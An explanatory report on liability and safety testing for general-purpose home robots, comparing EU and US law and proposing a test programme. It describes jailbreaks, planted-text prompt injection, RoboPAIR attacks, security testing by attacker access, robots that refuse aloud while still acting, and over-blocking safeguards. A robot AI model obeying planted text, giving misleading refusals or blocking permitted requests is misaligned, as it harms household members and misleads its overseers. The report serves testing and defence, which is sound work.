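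Under the Directive, software counts as a product whether it runs on the robot or in a data centre, and this explicitly includes AI systems. A digital service that the robot needs for one of its functions, such as voice control, counts as a component. An injured person can claim from the robot's maker, the maker of a defective component, or both. If the maker is outside the EU, the importer and the maker's authorised representative are liable too.

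A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the foreseeable behaviour of children and inattentive adults, and the effects of other devices in a smart home. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

Under the Directive, a company that "designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. A robot maker therefore can't defend itself by showing that no engineer programmed the robot to pour water on anyone.

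Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, a connected service or a missing safety update under the maker's control. The robot stays under the maker's control for as long as the maker can send updates. The Machinery Regulation lets a company avoid a new assessment for updates it has planned. The Directive partly fills this gap, because the company still has to pay compensation if a planned update makes the robot defective and someone gets hurt as a result.

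Makers still escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the robot was under their control. This defence might cover injuries caused by an entirely new type of attack, but not by one that researchers published in 2024.

### How the Directive helps with proof

A visitor scalded by a robot has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them, but can't inspect the robot's planner. The Directive makes proof easier, partly by letting the court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results, once the visitor has presented a plausible case. The court can require this evidence in a form that people can understand, and can protect trade secrets by restricting who reads them.

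The court must presume that the robot was defective if the maker fails to disclose this evidence, if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. A robot that lacks a legally required log breaks such a rule. If the robot is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the injury.

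Even with the maker's documents, a case about a neural network may be too complex to prove in the usual way. The visitor then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the court will presume it. The Directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and says a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works to show that proof is too difficult. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with a log showing that the visitor knocked the robot's arm.

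### Which countries are ready

An EU directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries will miss the 9 December 2026 deadline for passing them. The table combines two law firms' publications: Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, which covers central and south-eastern Europe, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey of all 27 member states. Germany adopted its law after Reed Smith's survey, according to the governing coalition's announcement, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

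| Countries | Progress | Date of information |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania | Law adopted | October 2026 or earlier |
| Czech Republic | Bill in parliament, not adopted | November 2026 |
| Austria, Bulgaria, Poland, Romania | Draft published, not adopted | November 2026 |
| Netherlands, Slovakia | Bill in parliament | Late summer 2026 |
| Belgium, Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Slovenia, Sweden | Draft prepared | Late summer 2026 |
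| Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia | First steps, no published draft | Late summer 2026 |
| Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain | No known public progress | Late summer 2026 |

In a country that hasn't passed a law implementing the Directive, an injured person generally can't enforce it directly against a private company, but judges would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they could. Bulgaria's draft law would apply to products sold from 9 December even if parliament passed it after that date.

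National laws will also differ. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) notes that Finland's draft doesn't let makers defend themselves by arguing that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany and eight other countries keep that defence. Reed Smith adds that the Finnish and Swedish drafts may make it easier for claimants to show that their case is too difficult to prove.

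The EU had planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have helped injured people get evidence about high-risk AI and prove that a careless provider or user had caused the harm. The European Commission dropped the proposal in early 2025. Its absence matters most when the product isn't defective and the owner or an operator is to blame, because national fault rules then apply without this help.

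### One scalded visitor, five causes

Suppose a robot making tea spills boiling water on a visitor's arm, in an American state with rules like Florida's or in an EU country that has adopted the Directive. The law would treat the accident differently depending on its cause, even if it looked the same to the visitor.

| Cause | Who would probably pay in the United States | Who would probably pay in the EU |
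|---|---|---|
| The planner's own mistake | The maker | The maker, perhaps with the model's supplier |
| The owner's jailbreak | The owner, and perhaps the maker | The maker if a court finds a defect, otherwise the owner |
| A stranger's planted note | The maker, if it left out a reasonable defence | The maker, if the weakness was a defect |
| A remote operator's error | The operator's employer | The operator's employer |
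| An update the owner declined | The maker and the owner, in shares | The maker, if the robot was defective when sold |

If the planner failed to detect the visitor's arm, the visitor's claim in the US would be that the robot's design was defective. The visitor would need an engineer to show that a safer design was practical, such as a robot that stops pouring when anyone comes within half a metre. In the EU, the visitor could argue that pouring boiling water on a guest is an obvious malfunction, which would leave the maker to prove that the robot was not defective. A company that supplied the planner's model would also be liable if the model was defective, unless the fault lay in the robot's design or in the maker's instructions to the supplier. American law is less demanding of suppliers, who are generally liable only if the component itself was defective, or if they took a substantial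 part in building it into a product that the component made defective.

An owner who jailbreaks a robot to scald a guest has committed an assault and is liable under both European and American law. The maker's liability depends on why the owner did it. European law defines foreseeable use partly by "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", which would cover a child's prank but not a deliberate attack. After an attack, the guest would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect a robot to refuse such an order however it is worded. If a court agreed, the maker would owe full compensation even though the owner was also at fault. In the United States, the maker would argue that the assault was a superseding cause, and would have a fair chance of succeeding if the attack was deliberate.

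The systems differ most over the stranger's note. Under the Directive, a maker is no less liable when a third party has exploited a weakness in the product. The visitor must still show that the weakness was a defect, and experiments on planted text could help show this. Samarakoon and colleagues, for example, stopped most printed notes from working just by having the model check its plan. An American visitor could use the same result as evidence of a reasonable alternative design, but a jury might assign most of the blame to a stranger whom nobody can find.

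A remote operator's error is mainly a case of ordinary negligence. An American employer is liable for an employee's carelessness at work, so the visitor would sue the company and would have to prove that a reasonably careful operator would have seen the arm, but not that the robot had a defect. European countries have similar rules for employers, though the details vary. The Directive covers digital services but not services as such, and it is unclear whether a person steering a robot through a headset is providing a digital service. If the picture reached the operator half a second late, however, the visitor could claim that the connection was a defective component. If the owner was piloting the robot, the negligence would be the owner's.

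Suppose the maker had released an update that fixed the robot's pouring, and the owner had declined it. American courts normally stop plaintiffs from using improvements made after an injury as proof of a defect. This update came before the injury, so the visitor could use it to show that a safer design was possible. The maker would blame the owner for declining the update, and the jury would divide responsibility.

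In the EU, liability depends on when the robot became defective. If its pouring was already dangerous at the time of sale, the maker is liable, and the owner's refusal to install the update doesn't reduce the visitor's compensation. If the danger arose only later, for example because hackers discovered a new technique, the maker isn't liable under the Directive if the owner didn't install its security update. An owner who declined the update and was then scalded could receive less, or nothing, if the refusal was negligent. A parent's compensation could also fall if their child caused the accident, because courts can count the fault of anyone for whom the injured person is responsible.

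The difference in money can be large. Suppose the visitor's losses come to 300,000 dollars or euros, and a jury finds the maker 33% responsible, as in the Tesla case, and a vanished stranger 67%. In Florida, which makes each defendant pay only its own share, the maker would owe

$$0.33 \times 300{,}000 = 99{,}000 \text{ dollars}$$

and the visitor would probably never see the other $201,000. Under the EU's rules, a maker whose robot was defective would owe the full €300,000 and could try to recover part of it from the stranger. Some American states also let an injured person collect everything from one defendant, so the outcome would depend on where the kitchen was.

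### What owners sign and what insurers cover

A company usually can't use its terms of sale to escape a visitor's claim, because the visitor never agreed to them. American commercial law presumes that a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unfair, even if the buyer agreed to it. The Directive forbids any contract term that limits what a maker owes an injured person.

Companies can also shift risk to owners through arbitration clauses, which send an owner's claim to a private arbitrator instead of a jury. In 2024 Disney tried to force a lawsuit over a woman's death at a restaurant into arbitration, citing terms her husband had accepted for a trial of its streaming service. It gave up after public criticism. A robot that comes with an app and a monthly subscription gives its maker many chances to present such terms.

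Under an indemnity clause, the owner promises to reimburse the maker for claims by other people, so the visitor could win against the maker and the owner could then have to pay. The Directive's ban protects the injured person and doesn't clearly cover this arrangement, though European consumer law might make the clause unenforceable as unfair.

An American owner's home insurance would probably be the visitor's quickest source of money. Standard policies cover accidents to guests for which the owner is legally responsible, and many pay a few thousand dollars in medical bills regardless of fault. They generally exclude injuries that the insured person intended, such as those caused by the owner's malicious jailbreak. They also generally exclude injuries to people who live in the house, so a scalded spouse or child would have to claim against the maker.

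French law gives injured visitors another way to claim compensation. Under the civil code, someone who has custody of an object is liable for the damage it does, without proof of carelessness. A robot's owner might therefore have to pay for an injury caused by the planner's mistake, unless a court decided that the company running the software was in control.

Insurers have been cautious about AI. No insurer would cover the humanoid that Genatowski lived with. Verisk, which drafts standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies in January 2026. A robot maker whose policy included one might have no cover for its planner's mistakes. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions and for cover against new risks under the Directive, such as loss of data and psychological injury. The Chamber's brief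 for Tesla was also signed by the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members hold nearly 63% of the American property and casualty market and would have to pay many such verdicts.

### Proposals to change the rules

Some scholars would hold the maker liable even without proof of a defect. The law professor David Vladeck proposed this in 2014 for unexplained accidents involving driverless cars. The argument applies well to language-model planners, because a trial about why a neural network tilted a kettle could cost more than the victim's losses. The maker can also spread the cost over every robot it sells, and it is the only party able to improve them all. But a rule covering every injury would make the maker pay even when an owner deliberately used a robot to assault someone. Owners might also take less care, and prices would rise for careful and careless households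 alike.

Robot makers would prefer certification to give them a defence against injury claims. There is a precedent in American medical device law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocked many injury claims under state law. A similar defence would give robot companies a strong reason to seek certification and let them know in advance how safe their products had to be. At present, meeting a standard is useful evidence that a design is reasonable but doesn't settle the case, and the Consumer Product Safety Act explicitly provides that compliance with a federal safety rule doesn't remove liability.

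The objection to a defence based on certification is that a certificate covers only what the laboratory tested. The Supreme Court's case involved devices that the government had examined in detail before sale. No published robot standard appears to include a test for jailbreaks or planted text, so a defence introduced now would protect makers against claims about dangers that nobody had checked.

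Compulsory insurance would help most when the person at fault has no money or has disappeared, or when a young robot company has gone bankrupt. Drivers in most countries already have to carry it. The European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI in 2020, along with strict liability for those who operate it. Insurers could also charge less for robots with good safety records. But an insurer has to estimate the cost of claims for each robot:

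$$\text{cost per robot} = \frac{\text{injuries per year} \times \text{average payout}}{\text{number of robots}}$$

In the earlier illustration, 10,000 robots could cause between about 7 and 680 injuries a year. If the average payout were $50,000, claims would cost between about $34 and $3,400 per robot each year. An insurer facing that range would charge a high price or refuse coverage, and if insurance were compulsory, a refusal would keep the robot off the market. The EU has to evaluate the Directive by December 2030, including a review of the availability of product liability insurance.

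Duties on model suppliers would put pressure on the companies that can retrain a planner, since a robot maker that buys one usually can't. In September 2025 US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would class AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Suppliers can reasonably object that they don't choose the robot's hands, sensors or permitted commands, and may not know that a customer has connected their model to a kettle. The Directive already excuses a supplier when the fault lies in the finished product's design. It also lets small software firms agree with a robot maker that it won't recover compensation costs from them, though Covington notes that the German and Slovak drafts left that provision out.

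Event recorders would make it possible to find out who is liable. Investigators could distinguish between the five possible causes of the scald only if they had a record of the instructions, the plan, the software version and the person in control. Injured people would also need reliable access to that record. In the Tesla case, according to the *Washington Post*, the company had said it could not find the crash data, and the plaintiffs had to hire an expert to recover it from the car. The EU already requires event recorders in new cars.

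The main objection to putting a recorder in a home robot is privacy. It could capture arguments, visitors and children getting dressed, and an abusive owner might use it to watch the rest of the family. Car recorders limit this problem by storing only a few seconds around a crash. That would not work for a robot that pours boiling water on somebody, because no impact would trigger the recording. The robot would have to keep its records long enough for someone to request them after the accident, which would leave the household with less privacy.

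## How should a general-purpose home robot be tested?

A general-purpose home robot needs several kinds of test, because a robot that falls safely may still hand a child a knife. Laboratories can already measure some dangers well, such as a blow to the head. Researchers have run experiments on jailbreaks and planted text, but nobody appears to have published a validated test for either. A validated test gives the same result in different laboratories and predicts what happens in real homes.

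The most obvious difficulty is that nobody can list all the robot's tasks. In their 2025 report for the IEEE's humanoid study group, Prather and Keller conclude that testers can't try every action people will want from a humanoid, because the possible combinations outnumber the test methods anyone could realistically write. Nobody has proved that a robot that does well in set tests will also do well at real work, although Prather and Keller expect the two to be related.

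Updates make testing harder because they put earlier results out of date. Attackers also adapt. If a laboratory publishes the wordings of its test attacks, a maker can train the planner to refuse exactly those, while attackers switch to others.

Regulators could use fixed tests, approval for particular tasks and settings, a written safety case, gradual release with monitoring, or a combination of these.

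### Fixed tests for every robot

One approach is to give every robot the same tasks on the same equipment and require it to reach a pass mark, as garage door openers must. China's industry ministry supports this approach, and Xinhua reports that it wants more than 200 companies to promote and apply its planned humanoid standards by 2028.

Prather and Keller recommend starting with balance, which they consider the main obstacle to using humanoids around people. They outline six tests for a robot that moves loads in a factory. The last column of the table shows how a laboratory might adapt each test to a home.

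| Test | What testers measure | Possible household version |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still while pushed or pulled | Largest force withstood, time to recover | A weighted cord tugs one arm, as a child might |
| Walking on flat, sloping and uneven ground | Speed, stumbles and falls | A loose rug with toys on it |
| Carrying loads | Largest load, falls while loaded | A full laundry basket that hides the robot's feet |
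| Handling objects | Accuracy, how close the robot comes to losing its balance | A stiff oven door |
| Falling | Impact forces, final position | A fall beside a child-sized dummy |
| Physical contact with a person | Forces, the person's ratings of comfort and safety | Handing a cup to someone in an armchair |

The study group proposes that the standards body ASTM lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures, and ISO on safety thresholds. The closest follow-up in 2026 appears to be the *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, a proposal from NIST, the US government's measurement institute. One of the proposal's two contacts, Benjamin Beiter, co-wrote the study group's chapter on stability.

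NIST plans a small set of movement and handling tasks that any commercial humanoid should manage. Makers could run the tests themselves or use a test site, and NIST would combine the results. A buyer might therefore learn what humanoids in general can do, but not how a particular model scored. The tests measure capability rather than safety.

Fixed tests work best when the danger is physical and well understood. Any laboratory can repeat them, and buyers can use the results to compare robots. But Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a guide to European rules that checked for five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots and found that none had been published. *Humanoids 2025 Workshop* (2025) still listed how to measure stability, handling and interaction among the field's open questions.

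Even finished standards would not answer the main objection, that a maker can tune a robot for tests it knows in advance. Prather and Keller treat pass marks as only a first step, and would also require some guarantee that the robot will behave as well in use as it did in the tests, for example by switching to a safe fallback when conditions differ.

### Approval for particular tasks and settings

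A certifier could approve a robot to fold laundry in any home but to carry hot drinks only in homes without small children. *The Future of Humanoid Standards* supports the reasoning behind this. Prather argues there that a uniform approach can't cover both warehouse work, where the main concerns are stability and lifting, and care for older people, which adds physical contact and emotional trust.

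The study group's report includes a possible scale for classifying robots by the people they will meet. At level 0, fences keep everyone away from the robot. At level 3 it meets untrained adults, and at level 4 it meets children, older people and patients. A certifier could demand more evidence at each higher level, but a home can go from level 3 to level 4 when a grandchild comes to stay.

Approving a robot only for specific chores is attractive because it limits the robot to what the evidence supports. A maker could start with low-risk chores and add others as test results came in, and software such as AuthGuard-R could stop the robot from doing anything not on the approved list.

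The amount of testing grows quickly, however, as chores and household types are added. Suppose a maker wants approval for 40 chores in ten types of household, and the certifier wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in harm. This takes about 300 harmless runs in a row for each of the 400 combinations, or 120,000 runs in total. If each run lasts ten minutes, 50 robots working eight hours a day would need 50 days. A maker that updates the planner every month would have a new version before it finished testing the previous one.

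Approving each task separately can also miss dangers that arise between tasks, such as a bottle of oil left beside a burner. Limiting the robot to a fixed list of chores also removes the generality the buyer paid for.

### A written safety case

UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, is a well-developed version of the safety-case approach. It covers self-driving cars and, since its third edition, self-driving lorries (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). UL's *Intent and key principles* anticipates later standards that will adapt UL 4600 to particular products, but none appears to exist for home robots.

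In a safety case, the maker divides a broad claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot carrying a hot drink to show how many steps such an argument needs.

| Link | In the drink example | How it could break |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Deliver the drink | A new request arrives while the robot is holding the cup |
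| Safety requirement | Don't spill it on a person or an animal | The maker considered only people |
| Rule inside the robot | Keep away from anyone nearby | The rule leaves out the dog |
| Information | A recent view of the route | The dog has moved since then |
| Chosen action | Walk past the sofa | The rule and the old image both allow it |
| Physical result | The drink stays in the cup | The floor is more slippery than the robot predicted |

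Testing the planner alone covers only part of this chain. Tsai and colleagues cite 30 trials on a four-legged robot of CORE, a system that infers safety rules from camera images. CORE reliably enforced its correct boundaries, and the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or putting a boundary in the wrong place.

UL 4600 lists the topics that a safety case must cover, including risk analysis, testing, machine learning and changes over the product's life. According to the extract on GlobalSpec, an engineering reference site, the maker must consider misleading sensor data and inaccurate simulations. The maker must also assume untidy, unpredictable surroundings unless the safety case rules them out, an assumption that suits homes well.

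Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, a principal contributor to UL 4600, is a leading advocate of safety cases. He said in June 2026 that there was "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*). A safety case can cover chores that nobody has listed. For example, the maker could argue that the robot holds every open container of hot liquid below the height of a seated person's face, whatever the chore, and then test that one behaviour thoroughly.

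The main weakness of UL 4600 is how much it leaves to the maker. It sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk. It requires attention to security but doesn't specify the details, so a maker would have to decide how thoroughly to test for jailbreaks.

*Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says the assessor must be independent but can be an employee of the maker. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, while the development team's own experts judge its technical content. The maker doesn't have to publish the safety case or the assessment. Koopman says in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that when the assessor signs off, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room".

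A regulator could correct much of this by requiring an outside assessor, a public summary and a stated limit on risk. One limit may not be enough, because a robot with a low average injury rate could still be dangerous to toddlers. Koopman's *Embodied AI Safety* argues for meeting several safety constraints at once instead of minimising a single risk figure. For a home robot, those could include separate limits for children, frail people and visitors.

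### Gradual release with monitoring

A maker can also put robots in a few homes, watch them closely and expand only if the results are good. Prather and Keller support part of this approach. They want people to keep gaining experience with humanoids instead of blocking the robots until every standard is ready. Their report also discusses a renewable licence that would require continuing checks against safety benchmarks, an idea that came from interviews with 12 potential users.

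In Koetsier's article on humanoid safety, Erikk Cass of the training-data company iMerit says that a company earns trust by showing how its robots learn from unexpected situations and failures. Real homes produce situations that no tester would invent in a laboratory, and only testing in real homes can show how often hazards arise.

The objection to home trials is that families bear the risk while the maker learns. An adult buyer may have agreed to this, but a toddler or a visiting neighbour has not. A small trial without injuries also provides much less reassurance than it seems to, because rare injuries could easily fail to occur in it.

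### What an injury-free trial can prove

Suppose serious injuries happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

Showing that a robot causes fewer than one serious injury per million hours takes about three million hours of testing without a serious injury. One such injury during the trial raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to about 6.3 million.

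| Serious injuries during the trial | Hours needed | 100 robots, 20 hours a day | 10,000 robots, 4 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 million | 1,500 days | 75 days |
| One | 4.7 million | 2,370 days | 119 days |
| Two | 6.3 million | 3,150 days | 157 days |

A maker with 100 test robots would need more than four years to finish the trial, and would probably have replaced the planner many times by then. With 10,000 robots in homes, it could finish in eleven weeks, but it would have to sell the robots before it had the proof. A monthly update would interrupt even this shorter trial. In 30 days the robots would work 1.2 million hours, enough to show only that the rate is below 2.5 per million hours.

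The target is not especially strict, because at exactly one serious injury per million hours, those 10,000 robots would cause about 15 a year. A robot twice as safe as the target would have only a 22% chance of completing three million hours without a serious injury, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance. A regulator that banned a robot after a single serious injury would therefore reject many that met the target.

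The same formula shows what each stage of a gradual release can establish. The table assumes 90 days at each stage, four hours of use a day and no serious injuries.

| Homes in the trial | Hours | Highest plausible rate per million hours | Equivalent injuries a year in 1,000 homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36,000 | 83 | About 120 |
| 1,000 | 360,000 | 8.3 | About 12 |
| 10,000 | 3.6 million | 0.83 | About 1.2 |

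A record of no serious injuries in 100 homes is consistent with a robot that seriously injures someone in roughly one home in eight every year. If the maker then expanded to 1,000 homes for the next 90 days, up to 30 serious injuries would still be plausible. Expanding to only 200 homes would limit that number to six. Smaller steps take longer but expose fewer people to an undetected fault.

Test hours should count as evidence of safety only if the robot works without a remote operator and its tasks resemble ordinary use. Three million hours of folding towels, for example, is very little evidence that a robot can handle a kettle safely.

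### What a failed attack can prove

With attacks, testers count attempts instead of hours. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

RoboGuard stopped all 35 RoboPAIR attacks on a physical robot, but the attacks' true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 8%. Testers would need about 300 failed attacks in a row to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

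If an attempt to make the robot do something forbidden has an 8% chance of success, someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. A child who wants the robot to do something forbidden will easily make ten. Testers should report how often an attacker succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, as well as the success rate for a single attempt.

Repeating the same tasks weakens the evidence. If the 35 attempts covered only seven tasks, counting each task once would raise the highest plausible rate to about 35%.

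The calculation also applies only to the attack the testers used. Thirty-five failed RoboPAIR attacks provide no statistical limit on how often Blindfold, or an attack someone invents next year, would work. A larger sample doesn't help, so a laboratory needs people who try new attacks.

### A test programme for home robots

Most of the parts for a useful programme already exist in research or in other industries. The table shows how they could fit together.

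| Part | Measure | Who would run it | Does a validated method exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impacts and falls with child-sized dummies | Injury scores for the head and chest | An independent laboratory | Partly: from car testing, but not for falling humanoids |
| Household scenarios | Share of matched pairs that the robot handles correctly | An independent laboratory, using unpublished scenarios | None found |
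| Attacks | Share of harmful goals achieved within ten attempts, at each level of access | An outside security team | None found |
| Planted text | Share of false notes obeyed, and share of useful labels still read | The same security team | None found |
| False alarms | Safe requests blocked each week | The maker, with checks by the laboratory | Counting is easy, but no representative list of household requests exists |
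| Protective functions | Commands from the model that weaken a limit or a stop, which must be zero | A functional-safety assessor | Yes for simple circuits, not for balance |
| Retesting after updates | Change in each score | The maker, or the laboratory if the planner is new | No agreed rule on which tests to repeat |
| Incident reporting | Injuries and near misses per hour, for each software version | The maker collects the data and a regulator publishes it | Injury reports exist, but not public counts of the hours robots work unaided |

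The methods are strongest for physical dangers, which researchers have also concentrated on. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

### Dummies and protective functions

The physical tests should use the highest speed the robot's hardware allows, whatever speed the planner normally chooses. The laboratory would have the robot walk into a standing dummy, swing an arm into it, and trap the dummy's hand against a worktop. It would also cut the power at random moments while the robot carried a full jug, to see where the robot and the water landed. The dummy's position matters, as it did with garage doors, so the tests should include dummies posed as if crawling, lying down, and hanging on to the robot's leg.

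Engineers can check the protective functions by replacing the planner with a program that sends the most dangerous commands it can. If the arm stays within its force limit whatever the program sends, it will also do so with a jailbroken planner. The assessor would then go through every command available to the real model and confirm that none raises a limit, disables a sensor or delays a stop, a check that Unitree's Go2 would have failed.

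This check is especially useful because its result doesn't depend on the planner. A maker could replace the planner every month without repeating the check, as long as the protective parts and the list of commands stayed the same. Tsai and colleagues assume that the rest of the robot can't bypass the safety mechanism, and say that a compromised mechanism needs a separate security analysis. An assessor can turn the assumption about bypassing into a pass-or-fail test.

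### Household scenarios in matched pairs

A robot could pass a simple hazard test by refusing to do anything. Tsai and colleagues suggest preventing this by testing robots on pairs of scenes. In one example, the owner asks the robot to move a lamp that stands near a glass pitcher. In the first scene the lamp's cord is free, and in the second it is caught around the pitcher's handle, so moving the lamp would pull the pitcher off the table.

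A laboratory could give credit for a pair only if the robot moves the lamp in the first scene and protects the pitcher in the second, for example by freeing the cord. A robot that always refuses then scores zero, as does one that always goes ahead. If a robot were cautious at random, with probability $r$ in each scene, its expected score would be

$$r(1-r) \le 0.25$$

so a score well above 25% would show that the robot had noticed the difference.

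Another pair of scenes tests memory. In one, the robot wipes up washable paint with a dark cloth, and somebody interrupts it while it is rinsing the cloth. Later the owner asks it to wipe a pale chair. In the other, the robot finishes rinsing and checks the cloth before it gets the same request. The folded cloth looks the same in both scenes, so the robot has to remember whether it finished rinsing. Testers can use replaceable white fabric to measure any paint the cloth leaves behind.

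Interruptions should have their own test scenarios, because cancelling a chore doesn't undo what the robot has already done. If the owner says "never mind" while the robot is holding a pan of hot oil, the robot still has to put the pan down safely. Testers can substitute cold coloured water and a blunt plastic knife for dangerous objects, but they would have to check that the planner treats them as real.

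A laboratory could take part of its test setup from IEC's standard on household robot performance, including a test home with several rooms, door thresholds, cables, obstacles and different lighting. The laboratory would have to add stairs, a working kitchen and people.

Adult volunteers could take part once the robot had passed the tests with dummies. *Call for Reviewers* (Bagchi, 2026) describes a draft IEEE guide to designing studies of people and robots, which covers the treatment of participants. The laboratory should keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly, so that makers can't train their robots for them.

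### Attacks, planted text and false alarms

Whether an attack succeeds depends heavily on what the attacker can do, so a report that a robot "resisted attacks" means little unless it includes the attacker's level of access. Four levels would cover most household cases.

| Access | What the attacker may do | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Brief conversation | Speak to the robot a few times | A guest |
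| Unlimited conversation | Try new wordings for weeks | A child, an abusive partner |
| Knowledge of the design | Study the planner and guardrail, and practise on a copy | A researcher, or anyone using an attack that a researcher has published |
| Account access | Use a stolen login | An intruder |

At each level, the security team would try to achieve a fixed set of harmful goals, first with known attacks and then with its own. It should record the robot's movements as well as its replies, because some robots refuse an order aloud while carrying it out. The public report would give the access level, the number of attempts and the success rate, but not the wording of the attacks. For the stolen login, the team would measure how far the intruder got before the robot or the owner stopped the session.

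The tests with planted text should also score usefulness, because otherwise a robot that ignored all text would pass. Each false instruction should have a matching scene with a genuine label the robot has to follow. Nandi (2026), in *Researchers Propose Six-Gate Safety Framework for Autonomous Healthcare Robots*, reports a proposal to test hospital robots with misleading text, images and audio. A home version could play instructions from a television while the robot works.

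A limit on false alarms keeps makers from passing the attack tests with a robot that blocks nearly everything. If a regulator allowed one false alarm a week in a home where people make 40 safe requests a day, the limit would be one in 280 requests, or 0.36%. That is well below the 2.68% that Llama Guard wrongly blocked when it checked requests.

To show with 95% confidence that the robot meets the limit of one false alarm a week, it would have to handle about 840 safe requests in a row without a false alarm, or three weeks of requests in one home. This test is therefore one of the cheapest parts of the programme. Choosing the requests is harder, because a maker could fill the list with easy ones. Trial households could supply real requests instead, if they agreed to let the laboratory use them.

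### After an update and after an accident

The tests needed after an update depend on what it changes. After a correction to the speech software, testers should check whether the robot mishears orders and whether it takes them only from people allowed to give them. A new planner has to go through all the household scenarios and attacks again. New motor software could affect balance and force, so testers would have to repeat the tests with dummies.

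Detecting a small increase in harmful behavior takes many runs. Suppose an update doubles the share of harmful runs from 2% to 4%. Testers would need about 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Simulators can complete that many overnight, but a laboratory with real robots can't. A practical compromise is to run thousands of simulated scenarios after every update, repeat a smaller set on real robots, and send the new version to a few hundred homes before the rest. The maker also needs a way to restore the previous version quickly.

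Incident reports show whether the tests predicted the right dangers. An event recorder like the one proposed for liability cases could supply most of the details. The reports should also include near misses, which happen more often than injuries and can reveal a problem sooner. To allow an incident rate to be calculated, the maker would also have to publish how many hours its robots had worked without a remote operator.

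Missing reports can make a dangerous robot look safe. If owners report only one serious injury in ten, three million hours without a report shows only that the injury rate is below ten per million hours, rather than below one per million. A regulator could estimate the share of injuries that go unreported by contacting a random sample of owners each month and asking hospitals to record whether a robot was involved in an injury.
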